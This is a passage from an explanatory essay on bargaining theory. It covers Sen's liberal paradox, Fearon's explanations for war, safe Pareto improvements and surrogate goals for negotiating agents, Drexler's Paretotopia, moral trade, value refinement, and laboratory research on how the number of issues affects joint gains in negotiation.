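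Another response, from the critics Hillinger and Lapham, is to deny that liberalism protects acts that affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called their version of liberalism an "empty box". It would protect people's freedom to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion only if nobody minded, and he pointed out that liberals are needed precisely when somebody does.

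The paradox can arise even when a theory recognises that people understand the same event differently, for example that Prude may see corruption where Lewd sees literature. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle in such a theory.

If objections like Prude's count, few new freedoms are Pareto improvements in a society with strong and varied moral views. Hanson's optimistic thesis therefore depends heavily on his decision to set such objections aside.

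### Why costly fights happen anyway

Threats are much more destructive when someone carries them out. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders would ever go to war when both sides could agree to the same final division and avoid the destruction.

In his example, two states must divide $100. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to either side. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to war. More generally, suppose one side would win with probability p, and war would cost it a fraction c of the stakes and its opponent a fraction k. Both sides prefer peace if the first side's share is between p − c and p + k. This assumes that they can divide the stakes finely and don't enjoy gambling with them.

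More destructive weapons widen this range. If war cost each side $45, each would prefer peace for any share above $5. New weapons can therefore make more agreements acceptable to both sides while making failure to agree much worse. Fearon notes that economists reason the same way about lawsuits, so the puzzle is not limited to states.

He considers three reasons why the parties may still fight: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes they cannot divide. New capabilities can ease or worsen each.

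### Secrets and bluffs

If both states are certain that they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fully rational leaders could disagree this much only if they had different information. They could try to resolve this by sharing what they know, but both have a reason to lie. A state that claims it would fight for a province may get a better offer, so a state that wouldn't fight will make the same claim, and its rival learns nothing from hearing it.

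Signals are more convincing when they have a downside for the sender. For example, a state that is bluffing may hesitate to mobilise its army because mobilising creates a risk of war. But that means the states may have to risk war to find a peaceful deal.

Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan had announced that its chances were this good, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

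Secret improvements in military technology are therefore dangerous even if they leave the two sides evenly matched. Better inspection methods could ease the problem, although states will resist inspections that would also help an enemy plan an attack.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides may know everything about each other and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, a promise not to shoot is worthless. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter them either, because whoever is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

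States face this problem when a weapon favours whoever attacks first. Suppose a surprise attack in the $100 dispute wins 75 per cent of the time. Attacking is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side. An agreement would have to give each side at least $55 to keep both from attacking, but that takes $110 and they have only $100. An invention that favours the defender has the opposite effect.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, because the European powers had been at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks they more plausibly leave less room for agreement and so make other problems harder to solve.

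Economic growth can also cause a war if one side grows faster. In a simplified, two-year version of Fearon's model, two states divide $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both sums. The rising state has a 25 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 75 per cent chance next year. A war in either year costs each side $20.

For the declining state, fighting now is worth 75 per cent of $200, minus $20, or $130. If it waits, it can get at most $100 this year. Next year, war will be worth only $5 to it, so the rising state will offer it about that much. Waiting therefore brings at most about $105, so the declining state attacks. Both would do better under a deal that gave the declining state $150 over the two years and the rising state $50, because war is worth only $30 to the rising state. But under that deal the rising state would have to hand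 over $50 next year, when about $5 would be enough to avoid war.

In this model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects a future attack by its rival. The rising state might prevent the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees an example of this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains.

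The object in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. One of the Finns' main reasons for refusing was that they feared he would use the islands to press for more.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

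### Stakes that nobody can divide

The remaining explanation, that some issues may not allow a compromise, seems to fit value conflicts best. Fearon mentions abortion and the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne as possible examples but finds neither wholly convincing, because parties can pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for instance, have used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families.

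The dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could have reigned in alternate years, but Fearon supposes that nobody proposed this, because it would have violated so many conventions. Custom and domestic politics, rather than anything inherent in the throne, ruled out the compromise.

Greater wealth gives parties to a conflict more options for payment, but it doesn't make payment acceptable. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. Countries later became much richer, yet Fearon observes that leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries found it harder to trade territory than rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth, partly because of nationalism.

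Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. Two sides might both prefer drawing lots for a throne to fighting over it. But the loser may decide to fight anyway, and if both sides expect this, they have little reason to hold the draw.

### Making threats less destructive

A party facing threats could commit never to give in. But if the other side has committed to carrying out its threats, both will suffer. One proposed alternative is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021.

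Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that an ordinary contract to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma clearly helps both players, because everyone expects them to betray each other otherwise. It is less clear what would happen without a contract in the game of Chicken, where two players each choose to dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9. A contract to toss a coin over who swerves is worth 3 to each player on average. But if each expects the other to swerve without a contract, each hopes for 5 and refuses to sign.

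A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement about what would happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of *simulated conflict*. The parties make the same demands as before, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

Another version uses a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Mill Road has an AI agent negotiate for it, and gives the agent a strong aversion to something harmless, such as Elm Street tearing up a particular sheet of paper. The agent concedes to a threat against the paper as readily as it would to an equally credible threat of noise during services. Elm Street can then threaten the paper without weakening its position, and if the talks fail, Mill Road loses only a sheet of paper. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*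 (2026) notes that the method works only if Elm Street believes that the agent cares about the paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care about the paper slightly more than about the original goal, so that Elm Street has a reason to switch threats.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an apparently useless option can also help. They let the second player concede, a third choice that gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives them more. But the two players' combined total is 8 if the second concedes, compared with at most 6 in the other outcomes.

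The players can use this extra value by agreeing to a preliminary game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes in the real game and the first pays the second 3 in return, so the payoffs are (5, 3). Similar payments cover the other cases, except when both write "dare". In that case they hold a lottery between a real crash and both swerving, which gives each −2 on average.

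| What the players choose | Ordinary Chicken | With the preliminary game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| First dares, second swerves | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| First swerves, second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before and should make the same choices, but neither does worse in any row. They have to keep some risk of a crash, because both would dare if daring became harmless.

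Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to find out how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Allowing payments between the players made these improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they could be used to shift the gains from one player to the other.

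### Why a party might refuse

Someone may still reject a scheme that would leave everyone better off. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries mainly that a party will demand more once failure is less harmful, much as an insured driver may take less care. Elm Street might have asked for half the rent when a breakdown meant months of noise, but ask for 60 per cent when it means a torn sheet of paper. Mill Road would then have a good reason to reject the scheme.

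One remedy is for each party to make the same demands whether or not the other takes part. Whether this is enough is an open question. Elm Street might demand 60 per cent in either case, but only because it expected Mill Road to join. If it had known in advance that Mill Road would refuse, it might have demanded 50 per cent.

A party may also fear that others will stay out of the scheme and bargain harder against those who join. Or the parties may insist on different schemes, which brings back the problem of choosing one agreement from many. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study parties that act through computer programs. When the original programs would lead to a wasteful conflict, modified versions switch to an outcome that is better for both. Under certain assumptions, each party prefers to take part,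 and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. The parties must not expect those who stay out to punish those who join. They must also be able to check how each other's programs would have behaved in different circumstances, whereas people can rarely check each other's intentions so precisely.

A decision may also rule out a scheme before anyone proposes it. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it cannot reach anyone for approval.

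Even when everybody takes part, a surrogate goal or a simulated conflict doesn't change the parties' bargaining power. If Elm Street's loudspeakers would have reduced Mill Road's share of the rent from 0.6 to 0.4, a threat against the sheet of paper will do the same. Mill Road no longer risks months of noise, but Elm Street still has a reason to buy the loudspeakers.

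## Would great abundance make moral compromise easy?

Surrogate goals and simulated wars make failed talks less harmful, but each side still wants as much as it can get. Great wealth might weaken that desire. A congregation with a hundred halls has little reason to fight for one more, unless it wants the halls in order to convert the world.

### A thousand times as much

In a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked how conflict would change if AI automated nearly every human task, including research, and production soared. People usually think about dividing a total that grows by a few per cent a year, so one party's gain looks much like another's loss. Drexler thinks this changes when people can foresee the total growing a thousandfold.

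Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. The total then grows, and one party takes 90 per cent of it. The other party is better off than before only if the total has grown more than fivefold. With a total of 1.5, it has 0.15, less than a third of what it started with, but with a total of 1,000 it has 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

Drexler also assumes that people value additional resources less the more they have. He uses *logarithmic utility*, under which every doubling of a person's resources brings the same benefit. Growing from 0.5 to 500 takes about ten doublings, and going on to 900 adds less than one more. A party that settles for half therefore gets 92 per cent of the benefit it would get from nine tenths.

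A party that tries to take nine tenths also risks a fight. Drexler concludes that each party does best to aim for a share the others find reasonably fair. He calls the set of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia".

### How likely must a grab be to succeed?

A simple calculation shows how likely failure must be to deter a party from trying to seize more than half of the total. Suppose the total grows from 1 to *k*, and the party can either accept a peaceful half, 0.5*k*, or try to seize 90 per cent, 0.9*k*. In the first case, a failed attempt destroys the expansion and returns the party to its original 0.5.

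With logarithmic utility, the peaceful half brings a gain of ln *k* over the starting point, a successful grab brings ln(1.8*k*), and a failed grab brings nothing. The grab is worth trying only if its chance of success is above ln *k* / ln(1.8*k*). With linear utility, where twice as much is always twice as good, that chance must be above (*k* − 1)/(1.8*k* − 1).

The last two columns of the table instead show the case where the expansion goes ahead whatever happens and a failed grabber still gets a tenth of the larger total.

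| Growth of the total | Failure leaves 0.5: logarithmic | Failure leaves 0.5: linear | Failure leaves a tenth: logarithmic | Failure leaves a tenth: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 times | 80% | 53% | 73% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% | 73% | 50% |

Drexler's argument works well in the first of these columns. A party that would fight with a 50 per cent chance of winning when the total grows by half would need a 92 per cent chance when it grows a thousandfold. With linear utility, however, the required chance never exceeds 56 per cent. And if the fight doesn't threaten the expansion, growth makes no difference. The argument therefore holds only if returns diminish and the conflict endangers the expansion.

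Damage to what the parties already own adds little deterrence. If a failed grab also destroyed half of the grabber's original holdings, the logarithmic threshold for a thousandfold expansion would rise only from 92 to 93 per cent. Almost all the deterrence comes from the future that the parties would lose, which a nuclear war might well destroy but a quiet campaign to rewrite the tax code or the rules of ownership probably wouldn't. So abundance is a better argument against war than against subtler ways of taking more than a fair share.

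### The victim may give in

Great abundance makes a grab less rewarding, but by the same arithmetic it also gives the victim less reason to resist, which may make a grab safer. Suppose Elm Street demands 90 per cent and Mill Road can either submit or fight for half, at the risk of destroying the expansion. If the total grows by half, submission leaves Mill Road poorer than it is today, so it should fight. If the total grows tenfold, submission doubles Mill Road's resources, and with logarithmic utility it should fight only if its chance of securing half is above 30 per cent. With a thousandfold expansion, that threshold rises to 77 per cent.

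Mill Road might resist anyway, out of anger at the unfairness or fear of a neighbour with nine times its resources. Drexler addresses the fear in a later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argues that the weaker party could have defences good enough to keep it safe, although he says this needs more investigation. He admits the wish for power over others would remain a problem. Differences in rank would also remain. In the 2018 talk, he imagined a future in which billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. Whether the poor would be content with that depends on how much they care about relative standing.

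### Before and after the expansion

Drexler himself doubts that a single utility function can describe choices across such large differences in wealth. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers someone who receives $100,000 a year. Logarithmic utility implies that going from $100,000 to $200,000 matters exactly as much to this person as going from $100 million to $200 million. He points out that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall, so how much an outcome matters to people depends on what they have when they consider it.

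This doubt about the model strengthens his conclusion for people deciding today, to whom half of a thousandfold expansion and 90 per cent of it may look almost the same. But it also means they may change their minds later, because someone who has become used to $100 million a year may badly want a second $100 million.

Drexler therefore stresses that his argument concerns one decision about the whole expansion, not a series of small ones. Seventeen increases of 50 per cent amount to roughly a thousandfold expansion, but a party that looked only at the next increase would always face the 41 per cent threshold. At 3.5 per cent a year, about the usual rate of global growth, an economy takes 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. For a single decision to work, the parties have to foresee the expansion, agree on shares beforehand, and be unable to reopen the agreement once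 they are rich. As in Fearon's case of rising and declining states, such promises are hard to make credible.

Drexler also concedes that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict. He expects its historical effects, such as religious and ethnic hostility, to persist even if the competition disappeared. People who disagree about what is right would still need something to offer each other.

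### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) argued that differences in people's moral views can make an exchange between them possible, and he called such an exchange a *moral trade*. In the purest cases, each party judges that the trade makes the world better.

In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives these charities a tenth of his income but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other considers important, and neither has to change their mind about ethics.

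Moral trade is possible even when the parties take opposite sides. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each believes their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then regard the two original gifts together as equivalent to $500 for gun rights. She should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights. Elm Street and Mill Road could likewise stop paying missionaries to convert each other's members and fund a food bank together.

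The main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating steak, which she can check at least occasionally. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may be unsure of that. Ord adds that people may start doing something objectionable in the hope that others will pay them to stop. The result may also displease outsiders, such as a supporter of gun control who doesn't care for Oxfam. He expects the benefits to outweigh such harms if people of all moral views take part.

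Few people have made moral trades outside politics. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of people used websites to offer to swap votes with people in other states. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Ord doubts that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, but he thinks they could still be large.

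### Dividing the galaxies

Victoria and Paul could make their deal without any new technology. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, considers how much further such trades could go in a vastly richer civilisation. They ask whether a minority of people who aim at what is truly good could bring the future close to the best possible one by bargaining with everyone else.

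In one example, most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way, and the second could have every other galaxy within reach. Both would get almost everything they wanted, even if the second group were much smaller. This deal works because the groups value different resources. Groups might also trade because they differ in patience, in willingness to take risks, or in how strongly they prefer resources close to home.

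Sometimes the parties needn't divide anything. If some people think that only bliss makes a life good and others care mainly about wisdom, they could jointly create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls something that serves two moral views at once a *hybrid good*.

Suppose the Elm Street congregation controls 90 per cent of all resources and the Mill Road congregation 10 per cent, and both have linear utility. If each spends its share on its own ideal, Elm Street achieves 90 per cent of what it could with all the resources, and Mill Road 10 per cent. Now suppose they discover a hybrid good that serves each ideal 80 per cent as well as the best use for that ideal alone. If they spend a quarter of all resources on the hybrid and the rest on Elm Street's ideal, Elm Street achieves 95 per cent and Mill Road 20 per cent. Whatever their initial shares,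 both can gain if the hybrid's percentages for the two ideals add up to more than 100.

Real congregations that worship different deities may have trouble finding a practice that satisfies both. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both care about worship but worship different deities, and a third who cares mainly about the environment. Each worshipper probably has more to gain from trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because nobody can devote one act of worship to both deities. Groups whose values seem similar can therefore gain less from trading with each other than groups that care about different things.

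The essay is more optimistic about the practical obstacles. AI systems much more capable than people could search for deals on everyone's behalf at very little expense, and might make unbreakable contracts. Victoria could then check what Paul eats, though she might still not know what he would have done otherwise.

### Agreement that runs out

People with very different moral views now agree on many improvements, such as curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. Forethought attributes this to health and wealth being useful for almost any purpose, and warns that the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both and people have to decide what to use them for.

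As people become better able to produce exactly what they value, the best outcome by one view may become nearly worthless by another. For example, a person who thinks that only pleasure matters and a person who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. But with enough technology, the first might try to create beings that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences to satisfy. The second would see little value in this.

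Even two people who agree that pleasure is the only good may disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most experiences achieve less than half as much value as the best ones for the same resources. If so, few compromises would qualify as hybrid goods.

More reflection might also move people's views further apart. The essay compares people to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres they must still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. In a simple model where each person's views drift at random, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves their views ten times as far apart on average.

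People don't reflect at random. Many moral disputes rest on factual disagreements that better knowledge could settle. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Random drift is too pessimistic a model for these disputes, but it is a useful reminder that people who agree about the next improvement may not agree about the final one.

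### Wants without limit

Abundance may also change which desires people act on. Most people soon tire of extra meals and bedrooms, so as they grow richer, they spend more on whatever they tire of most slowly. This could be good news if that is altruism, but Forethought points out that selfish desires can be limitless too. Someone might want a thousand more years of bliss as much as the first thousand, or ever more galaxies, or more shrines to their own image.

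Such a desire can have no effect on how a person spends money today. Suppose a person gets a benefit of 10 ln *x* from spending *x* on ordinary comforts and a benefit of *y* from spending *y* on shrines. With a budget of 5, this person builds no shrines, because even the last unit spent on comforts adds about twice as much benefit as a unit spent on shrines would. With a budget of 5,000, the person spends 10 on comforts and 4,990 on shrines.

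This undermines Drexler's argument. If this person starts with 5 and each side's fair share grows to 5,000, trying to grab 90 per cent is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 56 per cent. Someone with linear utility would have the same threshold, yet this person's behaviour today shows only diminishing returns.

Unlimited wants also make moral trade harder. Forethought thinks that groups with linear values are unlikely to gain much from it unless they can find a hybrid good. Forethought also suggests that bargaining now could produce a different result from bargaining later, because people today might give up distant galaxies in return for comforts they would soon take for granted. Once they have those comforts, they may want the galaxies. Like Drexler's footnote, this suggests that it is better to agree before the expansion.

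Even people with linear values have some reason to compromise. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argued early on that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. But compromise here saves only what the fight would have destroyed, as in Fearon's account of war, whereas the two groups that divided the galaxies each got nearly everything they wanted.

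Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) offers a more hopeful reply. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as the end of factory farming. Suppose each of a million people can spend resources on simulations of themselves or on creating flourishing people. Each values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same quantity of flourishing people, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. If everyone switches to creating flourishing people, there will be a million times as many of them as one person could create alone. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though their values are linear.

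This gain depends on how many congregations take part, since two with the same preferences would each be 500 times worse off if they switched. It also depends on enforcement, because the deal is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Finally, it requires something that everyone values at least a little, which may disappear as views drift apart.

### Threats that somebody carries out

If moral trade becomes easy, moral extortion may too. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. As with Elm Street's loudspeakers, the threat can work without Alice carrying it out, and Bob is worse off than if she had never existed.

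Carrying out a threat may destroy far more value than the resources spent on it could have created. Suppose people devote 1 per cent of all resources to carrying out threats. If harms and benefits of the same size count equally, the value of the future falls by at most 2 percentage points, from 100 to 98 per cent of its maximum, because 1 point of good is lost and the harm takes away another. But if the harm from each unit of resources counts 100 times as much as the good, the harm outweighs everything that the other 99 per cent achieves.

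Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the prospects depend on which moral view is right. If a small but significant share of resources goes into carrying out threats, they think a future close to the best possible is likely only on views where there is a limit to how good the future can be, benefits can make up for harms, and harms don't weigh especially heavily. Without such threats, the outlook would be good on every view they consider except those where value increases linearly with resources. They therefore favour preventing threats even if that means giving up a lot, though they say they haven't studied the problem closely.

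They also doubt that law would be an easy solution. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but not every threat to do something that another person finds morally terrible. It also isn't obvious that everyone would accept a stricter law. And a majority could use the law to ban things that a minority values but it doesn't, which would prevent some of the best trades.

Their most practical suggestion concerns groups that are easy to satisfy. A group that would be content with one planet, or one galaxy, could have nearly everything it wants with a tiny fraction of all resources. Abundance makes compromise with such a group easy, as long as nobody threatens its share.

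### Looking more closely at what people want

Parties to a conflict sometimes already have better options that they haven't noticed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they think they can only divide the orange or fight over it. When they think harder about what they want, they realise that the arborist needs the seeds and the baker needs the rind, so both can have all that they care about.

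London and Mohseni use the term *value refinement* for distinguishing different ways of carrying out a broad option, such as "divide the orange". Suppose someone values the broad option at 5 and then realises that it covers two equally likely versions, worth 7 and 3. The average is still 5, but the person can now choose the version worth 7. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, refinement has a positive expected value. They also show that it may reveal an option that is better by two conflicting values, such as honesty and compassion, so the person doesn't have to trade one off against the other. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

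Their most ambitious theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. One player splits an action into two versions, whose payoffs differ from the original's by unpredictable amounts. If both players prefer the same version, the player who split the action stops using the other, and the total payoff tends to rise. If they disagree, the total is on average no lower than before. The game therefore becomes positive-sum on average, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that both players gain.

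The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Refinement costs nothing.
- Neither player expects it to make the original action better or worse on average.
- Both players have the same beliefs about how it may turn out.
- They reach the *equilibrium* with the highest total payoff (an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone).
- What the players discover doesn't tend to help one and hurt the other.

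The last assumption is the least likely to hold in a value conflict. As worded, the theorem rules out only perfectly opposed discoveries, but its proof also assumes that discoveries have no general tendency to be opposed. For example, Elm Street might think harder about joint services and realise that it really wants to sing the hymn that Mill Road considers blasphemous. London and Mohseni also model people who work out more precisely what they already value, so the theorem doesn't cover Forethought's worry about people whose values change as they reflect.

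London and Mohseni reach a similar conclusion about bargaining. Two parties in symmetrical positions divide something, then discover that it has two parts that they may value differently. Under the Nash rule, both do better on average, and the gains are largest when each cares most about the part that matters least to the other. In the orange example, both parties' payoffs double.

But their proof assumes that neither party can lose under the Nash rule when the feasible set grows, and the example of the renovated building shows that this is false. A party can also lose from refinement. Suppose the congregations share a hall and a kitchen equally. For either room, a quarter of the time is worth 0.5, half is worth 0.75, and three quarters or more is worth 1, with value changing linearly between these points. Each congregation therefore starts with 0.75. They then discover that Elm Street cares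 only about the hall, while Mill Road gives the hall 80 per cent of the weight and the kitchen 20 per cent.

If failing to agree would leave both with nothing, the Nash rule now gives Mill Road the whole kitchen but only three eighths of the time in the hall. Elm Street's payoff rises to 0.875, and Mill Road's falls to 0.70. (The theorem requires smoothly diminishing returns, but curving the payoff lines slightly wouldn't change which side loses.) If each congregation was equally likely to be the one that cares only about the hall, each can expect a payoff of about 0.79 beforehand. So both have good reason to start the conversation, even though one will regret it.

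## Negotiation experiments: does adding issues raise joint gains?

The arborist and the baker both gained when they realised that their dispute over an orange involved two issues, the seeds and the rind. Other negotiators can try to do this deliberately by adding issues. Psychologists have studied bargaining over several issues in the laboratory for about 50 years and have found that people often miss much of the extra value that more issues make possible.

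### Trading one issue for another

*Logrolling* means conceding on an issue one cares less about in return for a concession on an issue one cares more about. Elm Street wants an early start and Mill Road wants the kitchen at lunchtime, so they can make such a trade. The table shows what each settlement would be worth to them, with Elm Street's payoff first.

| Issue | Elm Street gets its way | They meet halfway | Mill Road gets its way |
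|---|---|---|---|
| Starting time | (8, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Kitchen | (2, 0) | (1, 4) | (0, 8) |

If Elm Street and Mill Road meet halfway on both issues, each gets a total payoff of 5. If Elm Street chooses the starting time and Mill Road gets the kitchen, each gets 8. The *joint gains*, the sum of what the parties obtain from an agreement, rise from 10 to 16. Negotiation is *integrative* when this sum depends on which agreement the parties reach.

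Negotiating both issues lets the congregations make trades that would be impossible with only one, though neither can see the other's payoffs.

### Expanding the pie

The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When More is Less* calls it an article of faith among negotiators that expanding the pie, for example by adding issues, makes the parties better off. Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) supplied much of the theory behind this belief, pointing out that negotiators can choose which issues to discuss and whom to include, and that these choices can decide the outcome.

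Sebenius thought that adding issues can create a deal where none was possible, but can also destroy one or let a powerful party take more for itself. Suppose Mill Road owns a hall and wants at least £60 a week for it, while Elm Street will pay at most £50. If they add the kitchen, which is worth £30 to Elm Street and costs Mill Road £10 to share, Elm Street will pay up to £80 and Mill Road will accept £70, so they can agree. But suppose Mill Road also insists that Elm Street give up a hymn, which Elm Street would pay £40 to keep singing. Elm Street will then pay at most £40 for the hall and kitchen. Even if Mill Road would accept £20 less in return, it still wants £50, so they can no longer agree.

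Adding parties can help too. In one of Sebenius's examples, the owner of a business cannot sell it because the only buyer is more worried about risk than the owner. Suppose the business will be worth £100,000 on average. The owner would accept £90,000, but the buyer will pay only £80,000. If the buyer brings in three equally cautious partners and they share the proceeds, each bears a quarter of the risk. In Sebenius's model, the group's total discount for risk falls from £20,000 to £5,000, so the four can offer up to £95,000.

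### Thousands of negotiations

*Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined results from many studies of integrative negotiation, with data on joint gains from 38,063 negotiations and on how often talks ended without a deal from 21,271. The number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three issues. Beyond three, more issues were associated with lower joint gains. The number of issues had no detectable effect on how often talks ended without a deal.

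Warsitzka's doctoral dissertation, *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (2020), contains an earlier version of this analysis, covering 22,914 negotiations from 172 articles. A standard meta-analysis would combine experiments that vary the number of issues, but Warsitzka found only six in which people negotiated with each other, so he compared tasks across studies instead. For example, he could compare how well people did in one laboratory's three-issue market and another's eight-issue car sale. He measured success as a percentage of the highest joint profit the task allowed and excluded failed negotiations.

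On average, negotiators achieved 85 per cent of the maximum. In this earlier version, the decline starts after five issues rather than three. The dissertation reports a decline of 2.33 percentage points for each further issue, but by its own formula that number is the change in the slope at five issues. After that point, the decline is about 1.4 points per issue. Separate analyses of tasks with five or more issues put it between 1.6 and 2 points. Experienced negotiators did about 2 points better than novices, and larger teams also did better, but neither experience nor team size reduced the decline from extra issues.

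Negotiators can achieve a smaller percentage of the maximum joint gain and still gain more in total. If an added issue lowers their share of the maximum from 85 to 83 per cent, their joint gain still rises as long as the issue raises the maximum by more than about 2.4 per cent. By this measure, adding an issue is usually worthwhile if it has real value, but not if it merely complicates the talks.

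However, 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. In one task from Warsitzka's own experiments, two people who split every issue down the middle already get 75 per cent of the maximum. A pair that reached 85 per cent in that task would have achieved only about two fifths of the possible gain from trading.

The finding about failed talks is harder to interpret because laboratory tasks usually include some deal that both parties would prefer to none, so most pairs agree however many issues they have. Such tasks cannot show how often an extra issue makes a deal possible when there was none before, as the kitchen did for Elm Street and Mill Road.

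### More ways to settle each issue

Adding possible settlements to each issue also expands the option space. If a hall is available all morning instead of only at nine or eleven, for example, the congregations have many more starting times to choose from. In the dissertation, among tasks with at least five issues, each additional option per issue was associated with a drop of about 1.1 percentage points in the share of the maximum that negotiators achieved.

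This result appears only when the analysis controls for the number of issues. Without that control, the number of options made no significant difference across the tasks as a whole. In one of Warsitzka's experiments, pairs who negotiated over nine issues also did better with five options per issue than with nine, although the maximum they could achieve was the same. But the steps between options were larger with five options, which may have made the parties' different priorities easier to notice. The evidence that extra options do harm is therefore weaker than the evidence about extra issues.

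### Different tasks and random assignment

Comparing tasks across studies can show whether a pattern holds for many kinds of people and bargaining problems. Warsitzka's data include students, business students and practitioners, who negotiated over jobs, joint ventures and sales. But an eight-issue task may also differ from a three-issue task in its subject, time limit and payoffs, and any of these could explain a difference in results. In the earlier version, about three quarters of the variation in success was between articles rather than within them.

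The exact threshold is also uncertain, since it was five issues in one version and three in the other. Most tasks in the earlier version had three to eight issues, so we can infer little from them about a peace conference with 50.

Arnold and O'Connor, in *When less is more*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning people to negotiate different numbers of issues. They had 312 students negotiate in pairs about a class trip and project. Some pairs had three issues and others seven, but the total number of points was the same. In both versions, splitting every issue would give each person 650 points, and making all the best trades would give each 1,000.

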